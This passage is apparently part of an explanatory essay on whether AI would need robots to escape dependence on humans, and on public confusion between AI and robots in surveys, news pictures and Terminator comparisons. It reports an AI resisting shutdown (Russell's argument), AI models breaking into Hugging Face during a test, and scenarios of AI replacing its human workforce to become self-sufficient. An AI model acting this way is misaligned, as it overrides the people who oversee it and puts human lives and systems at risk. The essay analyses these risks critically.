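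The doubling time matters much more and is the least certain number. Humanoid output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but Denain and Rivière call that period anomalous because production began near zero and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. If the pace continued, manufacturers would have to make 12.8 million in 2030, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible even after a sudden surge in demand. The supply of precision gearboxes for the joints limits production most. Present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any, and current expansion plans would support 1.5 to 3 million by 2030. Doubling every year would require 800,000 in 2030, which fits within those plans and is less than the 1.2 million that Bank of America expects.

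With one robot per hundred workers, an AI would still be far from independent of people. Matching the workforce one for one would take another 6.6 doublings, or fewer if the robots worked through the night. The ratio also doesn't measure what the robots can do. On the same assumption about the workforce, the 5 million industrial robots already in factories amount to one per 400 manual workers, and industry still cannot run without people.

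An AI that planned to replace its human workforce with robots would also need some of those workers to build the first waves of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

### The last few tasks

Binder argues that a few jobs only humans can do would barely slow the growth of a robot economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to doubts about growth, but it does not show that the economy could do without people, because an economy that needs them for even one essential task would stop if they were gone.

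Lee thinks the remaining tasks will be hard to eliminate because they are scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole, and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams. He also doubts that written instructions would be enough to run a chip factory. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

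Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that software is the main problem, so existing bodies could become useful quickly once it improves. Lee puts more weight on hands, batteries and repairs. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week can't replace a person, however good its software is. He mentions Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but that still hasn't happened.

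Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are correspondingly far apart, though both admit to a lot of uncertainty. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. Neither forecast is based on a model of the whole supply chain.

Cotra also warns that the replacements may not be familiar kinds of robots. A superintelligence might direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. These would still be physical actuators, but people could not anticipate them by counting humanoid robots. Lee accepts that this could happen, but thinks the technology might take decades to develop.

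Lee would still watch humanoids closely. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and leave the rest to people, so a rapid spread of useful humanoids would suggest that machines were taking over the remaining work too. Binder expects robot arms, self-driving excavators and machines on wheels to do most of the work, in factories redesigned so that no task needs a human hand. If he is right, the number of humanoids could stay low even as the need for people disappeared.

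Cotra would prefer to measure directly how much AIs still need people, by mapping every step from the mine to the data centre and recording which ones people still do. She wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and to track that number over time.

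## How common the confusion is, and whether Terminator comparisons do harm

Cotra and Lee disagree about how closely to watch humanoid robots, but neither confuses the robots with the software that might run them. It is harder to say how many other people confuse the two. When researchers ask the public about AI, between 8 and 55 per cent mention robots, depending on who answers and how the question is asked, and mentioning a robot is not always a mistake.

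### What people say AI is

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and weighted the answers to match the population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 (25 per cent) mentioned robots. The paper's abstract reports this as 25 per cent who "thought it meant robots".

Saying that people confused AI with robots is a stronger claim than saying that they mentioned robots. Someone who wrote only "robots" may well have thought that AI means robots, but "a computer or robot that can learn" also mentions robots and is a reasonable description. The number who confused the two was therefore probably below the 156 who mentioned robots. The percentage also leaves out everyone who gave no description, and 156 is about 14 per cent of the full sample.

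Cave and colleagues consider robots a less accurate answer because robots are often not very intelligent, and because they are designed to act physically, which AI need not do. They still find the confusion understandable, because the two fields overlap and films often give AI a body. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. More people than Cave and colleagues had expected, 42 per cent, described computers doing things such as learning, thinking or deciding.

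Robots came up much less often in an American survey from February 2026. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while robots and science fiction together made up 8 per cent, as the Pew Research Center reported in *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026). Some of that 8 per cent named films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer few people would call a robot. But the question recorded only a first thought, and a person who said "ChatGPT" might have said "robots" next.

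An earlier survey shows that people can associate AI with robots without generally thinking of it as having a body. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 to describe AI in one word. Robots or androids were the most common answer, at 36.7 per cent. But when asked whether they tended to think of AI as having a body, only 16.3 per cent said yes, while 18.9 per cent said no and 51.2 per cent said it depended on the context. Even if everyone in the 16.3 per cent had also answered "robot", more than half of the people who gave that answer did not generally think of AI as having a body, and "robot" was probably just the first word that came to mind for them.

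German schoolchildren mention robots more often than any other group in this section. Henrich and colleagues (2025), in *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence*, asked 836 pupils aged 10 to 20 for three things they associated with AI. Before the release of ChatGPT, 55 per cent of pupils named robots. In mid-2023, 41 per cent did, and 39 per cent named ChatGPT. The two groups contained different pupils, and the second was almost two years younger on average, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole change. ChatGPT also did not simply replace robots in pupils' answers, since 17 per cent of pupils in 2023 named both, making this the most common pair.

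Asking for three answers also makes people more likely to mention robots. If each answer independently had a 25 per cent chance of being "robot", about 58 per cent of people (1 − 0.75³) would name a robot at least once. Real answers are not independent, since nobody would write "robot" three times, but the calculation shows that German pupils could mention robots twice as often as British adults without understanding AI any worse.

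In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for metaphors for AI and collected about 11,800 between May 2023 and August 2024. Robots accounted for 8 per cent, a little behind tools, brains and search engines. Their share rose during the study, while comparisons with computers became rarer. Metaphors are a poor measure of confusion, because a person who says that AI is like a robot may know that it isn't one.

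| Study | Who answered, and when | What they had to give | Share mentioning robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | 622 people in Britain, by 2019 | A description for a friend | 25% |
| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 Americans, 2020 | One word | 37% |
| Henrich and colleagues | 526 German pupils, 2021–22 | Three associations | 55% |
| Henrich and colleagues | 310 German pupils, 2023 | Three associations | 41% |
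| Cheng and colleagues | About 11,800 Americans, 2023–24 | A metaphor | 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 Americans, 2026 | The first technology that comes to mind | 8%, including science fiction |

The questions and countries in the table differ too much to establish a steep decline. Only two of the research teams repeated their question over time, and they found that robots became less common in German pupils' answers but more common in Americans' metaphors. Pew had never asked its question before. A decline is still plausible, because about half of American adults now use chatbots and so have an everyday example of AI that people lacked in 2020.

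Robots may also be popular answers because people can see them. Poles asked for examples of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car, according to *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*. A humanoid robot can be a good example of AI, as long as the person who names it knows that there are others. The same paper describes a survey in which 90 per cent of people knew that voice assistants use AI, but only one in three connected AI with online shops, video streaming and social media.

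### Workers' drawings

*How do employees imagine AI they want to work with* (Straka, Koch and colleagues, 2023) had 174 British workers draw an AI they would like to work with. The drawings were made in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Human figures were the most common, with 65 drawings, followed by robots, with 50. Only 18 people drew hardware such as a laptop or smart speaker, and 11 drew something from computer science, such as a network or a string of zeroes and ones. Nobody drew a smartphone, although many people use AI on one every day.

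Two-thirds of the workers therefore drew a person or a robot, a much larger share than mentioned robots in most of the surveys. The task must explain some of the difference, because software has no shape and anyone who has to draw it needs a stand-in. A face is also easy to draw with a mouse. Of the 65 human drawings, 37 showed only a face, and 12 of those were simple smileys, which are weak evidence that the people who drew them expect AI to have a body.

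The workers were also drawing the AI they wanted, which may differ from what they thought AI was. Few seem to have had the Terminator in mind, since nearly all the human figures were smiling, and the largest group of adjectives people attached to them, at 38 per cent, was words like "friendly" and "kind".

### Whether films shape what people believe

Nader and colleagues also looked for a connection between films and beliefs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. The connection appeared only when the researchers compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who did not. Of those who did, 108 of 455 (24 per cent) thought a takeover possible, compared with 33 of 175 (19 per cent) of those who did not.

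That difference is small and may be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.005, which would make chance an unlikely explanation, but a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about 0.19. Their calculation may also have included people with no opinion about realism.

Even a firm correlation would not show that films caused the belief. People could find *The Terminator* realistic because they already expect a takeover, or an interest in technology, for example, could affect both opinions. The people who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which is hard to explain if films mainly frighten their viewers. They may have had gentler stories in mind, since respondents were more likely to call *Her* realistic (54 per cent) than the *Terminator* films (35 per cent).

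Surveying the same people more than once gives somewhat better evidence about causes, because it can show whether their media habits or their attitudes changed first. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with a national sample of Americans in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Following technology news predicted later changes in people's support for AI. Watching science fiction did so only when combined with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology. This fits with how few British respondents mentioned a film, and suggests that cinema influences opinion less than its critics fear. But supporting AI differs from knowing what it is, and a film could affect one without the other.

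### Pictures in the news

Critics claim that robots dominate news pictures of AI. They include AI Myths, which objected to robots at keyboards, and Mustaklem, who compares a robot above an article on language models to a photograph of a pear above an article on apples. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) quotes this complaint and tests it on 818 images from six German newspapers and news magazines. The images date from 2019 and from the year after ChatGPT's release.

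The pictures showed people more often than anything else, usually someone the article was about. People made up 44 per cent of the objects that the researchers counted in 2019 and 45 per cent in the later period. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Many pictures contained several objects, so the share of pictures with a robot was somewhat higher. The researchers found 67 robots in 668 pictures from the later period, so at most about one picture in ten had a robot, compared with at most about one in four in 2019.

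Readers of these papers may nevertheless have seen more robots in the later period. The papers published more than four times as many pictures with AI stories, and the number of robots in those pictures rose from about 35 to 67. Almost all of the 67 were humanoid.

The critics are also closer to the truth about pictures that try to show the AI itself rather than a scientist or a manager. These depictions made up 37 per cent of the total in 2019 and 23 per cent later. If all the robots belong in this group, they accounted for roughly two in five of these depictions at first and three in ten afterwards. That is a large share, given that most AI has no body, but robots did not dominate.

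Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that pictures of robots mostly accompanied articles on suitable subjects. Only 8 per cent of articles on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, had one. But they define suitable subjects generously. They accept robots for articles on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, because engineers often use the method in robotics. The Go program AlphaGo also learned this way, although it had no robot body.

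Other studies have been less favourable to the press. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that an automated study by Zhai and others found that robots were the most common type of picture in online AI news and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They caution that the study does not name all its outlets or explain the automated method in detail. A comparison of *The New York Times* and *China Daily* found people in 72 and 85 per cent of the pictures respectively, but AI itself, when shown, was typically a humanoid robot.

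These findings may not conflict, because the researchers looked in different places. German quality newspapers can send a photographer to an interview, while a small website may have only stock images. The campaign group Better Images of AI invites people to search online for "AI images". That is a fair test of what an editor in a hurry will find, but it doesn't show what newspapers print.

### What the word "robot" and pictures of robots change

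Critics assume that robot words and pictures distort people's judgement. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on words. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". People who saw "robot" imagined something more tangible than people who saw "artificial intelligence". They also thought it easier for humans to control, which is surprising if the word makes people think of the Terminator.

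The same people compared how well the thing they had read about and a human would do 13 tasks, including diagnosing illness, predicting the weather and spotting danger on the road. The choice of term made no measurable difference. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human hid an effect, because people may have stopped thinking about the particular term and treated every term as meaning "not a human".

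In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. Either a factory assigned a maintenance job to an employee called Chris, or a customer service centre rated Chris's calls. Versions of each scenario differed only in what the decision-maker was called. People trusted a "robot" more than an "artificial intelligence". For the maintenance job, they trusted the robot about as much as a human manager, but trusted the artificial intelligence less.

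The word "robot" did change judgements in these experiments, but it made a system sound more manageable. The setting probably contributed, since factories have used robots for decades and nobody in the story was in danger. The result might reverse in an article about weapons. But it gives reason to worry that people will be too relaxed about software because someone has called it a robot. Other names matter too. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot", although neither word suggests a body.

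Evidence about pictures is more limited. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bingaman and others that combined images of AI with short texts. Some people saw a menacing character such as Skynet or Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, and others saw a friendly helper robot. The text presented AI either as progress or as something that might get out of control. Support for AI was highest among people who saw a friendly image with the text about progress, and lowest among those who saw a menacing image with the text about losing control.

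This study shows that a picture can reinforce a text, but it compared frightening images with friendly ones, and both sets included robots. To test the critics' complaint, researchers would have to give people the same article with a picture of a robot, a picture of a data centre or no picture, and then ask them what AI is and which of its risks need attention. Without such an experiment, the claim that robot pictures do harm is plausible but unproven.

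### Objections to the Terminator comparison

Cave and colleagues worry that imagining AI with a body will lead the public to think about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of bias in algorithms. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants, tracks people or breaks into computers has nothing to photograph, and the people it affects may never learn that it exists. The Royal Society similarly warned that too many humanoid images could contribute to a misinformed debate and so affect research, funding and regulation.

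Results from the survey by Nader and colleagues fit this argument. Among people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 45 per cent said that AI could carry out surveillance and 54 per cent said it could replace human jobs. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 59 and 69 per cent. As with belief in a takeover, the films may not be the cause of these differences.

The public as a whole, however, does not seem preoccupied with robot uprisings. In that survey, 624 people said AI could replace jobs and 532 that it could carry out surveillance, while only 228 thought it could take over the world. In Britain, 51 per cent were concerned that people would rely too much on machines and lose jobs and relationships to them, and 45 per cent that computers would become more powerful than people. People can evidently worry about more than one danger at once. Neither survey shows whether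 this holds for bias, because neither offered bias as an answer.

Another objection is that the comparison makes a serious concern look silly. Nearly half of the Americans in Nader and colleagues' survey called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic. If a warning about AI reminds listeners of a film they find absurd, they may dismiss the warning too. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a member of a British focus group on AI in medicine who had first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to be "a fantasy world".

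One remark can't show how common this reaction is, and some people do separate the film's plot from the worry about AI. Nader and colleagues showed focus groups clips from *Terminator 2*. One participant thought an AI disaster was realistic but expected it to look nothing like the film. The participant imagined something close to Bostrom's paper clip example: a system, brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another, that destroys the world by accident while trying to improve some product.

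The comparison could also give false comfort. People who expect the danger to come from an army of androids might see that humanoid robots struggle with laundry and conclude that there is plenty of time. They would be wrong about any harm that software can do through a network or with human helpers.

### In defence of Skynet

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, defends Skynet as a fair picture of the worry. The case is strongest without the android. In the story, people build a system to protect them and give it control of weapons, and it treats their attempt to switch it off as a threat. Russell expects a real superintelligence to resist being switched off for a similar reason, and his argument doesn't depend on the system having malice or a robot body.

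Denying the resemblance can mislead as well. When a researcher says that the concern is "nothing like *The Terminator*", a listener may conclude that nobody seriously expects AI to kill large numbers of people. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect that, and titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would be more accurate to say that the danger does not depend on robots, hatred or time travel.

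The comparison's other advantage is familiarity. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 44 per cent of people had already come across the idea that AI might make computers more powerful than humans. A speaker who mentions Skynet can start from that idea instead of having to explain it. Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence still applies, because a listener who starts from one story may never consider others.

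Much of the disagreement over Terminator comparisons arises because *The Terminator* contains two machines, an android and a network called Skynet. Critics of the comparison are usually thinking of the android, and defenders of Skynet. Skynet is a reasonable illustration of people losing control of software, but the android is a poor guide to how that software would do harm. Writers can avoid most of this disagreement by saying which machine they mean.

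Fiction can also influence decisions about real robots. In 2020 the New York police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics, which reminded many residents of a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar machines hunt people. Members of the City Council mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the purchase, and the city's contract ended in April 2021. Nader and colleagues present this as a lesson for designers. It is hard to know how much the episode contributed, since people can object to police robots without having seen it. The comparison was between two robots, so it did not confuse a machine's body with its software, though it may well have exaggerated what the police dogs could do.

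### "Killer robots" and the weapons talks

Campaigners against autonomous weapons chose the name Stop Killer Robots, which is more accurate than it sounds. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets is a robot because it senses its surroundings, moves and applies force, and it kills. But people are likely to picture a metal soldier. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI people associated with entertainment, 527 of the 1,222 respondents chose killer robots, more than chose any other image except helpful robots.

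The great merit of the name "killer robots" is that people remember it. Diplomats use the term "autonomous weapons systems", which would catch the attention of few newspaper readers. In November 2026 the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, which suggests that the name has at least not prevented governments from taking the subject seriously. It is harder to say whether the name helped, because those governments were also thinking about wars in which drones were widely used.

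The picture could still cause trouble in the details of a treaty. A government might promise never to build android soldiers while buying small aircraft that select their own targets, and much of the public might think the promise had solved the problem. The name is also a poor description of software such as Lavender, which only recommends targets. Campaigners worry about these systems too, but it is awkward to explain why with a slogan about robots.

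### The name "Skynet Day"

"Skynet Day" refers to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. No robot was involved. The name implies several things about what happened, some much better supported by evidence than others.

The first is that software did something seriously wrong that nobody had told it to do, which is correct and is the best argument for the name. "Security incident", the term in Hugging Face's disclosure, could also describe a break-in by a person and leaves out that the intruder was an AI. The name also correctly suggests that the software needed no body, at least to people who remember that Skynet is the network.

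The name also suggests that a machine has become self-aware, as the network does in *Terminator 2* before it attacks. A break-in is not evidence of self-awareness, because a program can find a weak password or a faulty server without experiencing anything, just as a chess program can find a winning move.

The incident also does not show hostility to people. The models may have been pursuing the goal of the test in a way its designers had not foreseen, which would still be worrying. An AI that breaks rules to finish a task calls for different precautions from one that is trying to destroy its makers, even if both break into the same computer.

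Finally, the word "day" suggests a turning point after which people are no longer in charge. In the film, billions die within hours of the network becoming self-aware. Hugging Face was able to investigate the July break-in and publish its findings. A similar incident might one day be harder to contain, but that is a forecast that the July incident only partly supports.

An editor who illustrated the story with a red-eyed metal skull would suggest that a robot was involved, when none was. Readers might then wonder how a robot got into the building, and miss the more useful question of why a system under test could reach another company's computers.

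### A dancing robot and a warning about AI

In June 2026 the Indian news agency IANS ran an article that paired an incident in which a dancing robot struck a boy with a warning about AI that improves itself. Both are reasonable subjects for a news story, but neither is evidence for the other.

The blow came from machinery moving near a child. An investigator would need to know how close the boy was, how fast the limb moved, whether anyone could have stopped the machine in time, and whether a stored sequence, an operator or a learned model controlled the movements. If it was a stored sequence, the accident may have involved no AI. Any of the three could have caused the blow without an intention to hit anyone. A barrier, a greater distance or a weaker motor would help in every case.

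The warning about self-improvement concerns software that does the work of AI researchers. If AI systems could design better AI systems, which then designed better ones still, their abilities might grow faster than people could test or supervise them. Evidence of how likely this is would include how much AI research the systems already do and how good their ideas are. A robot's clumsiness at a public performance is not evidence of either, and keeping the audience farther away would not reduce the risk from self-improvement.

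The argument about self-improving software would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever built a dancing robot, and a robot repeating a stored routine could have hit a child who stood too close even if AI research had stopped years ago. The two subjects would be connected only if self-improving AI began to write much better software for controlling robots. That could happen, and it might make robots either safer around children or more dangerous, but the accident in the article is not an early example of it.
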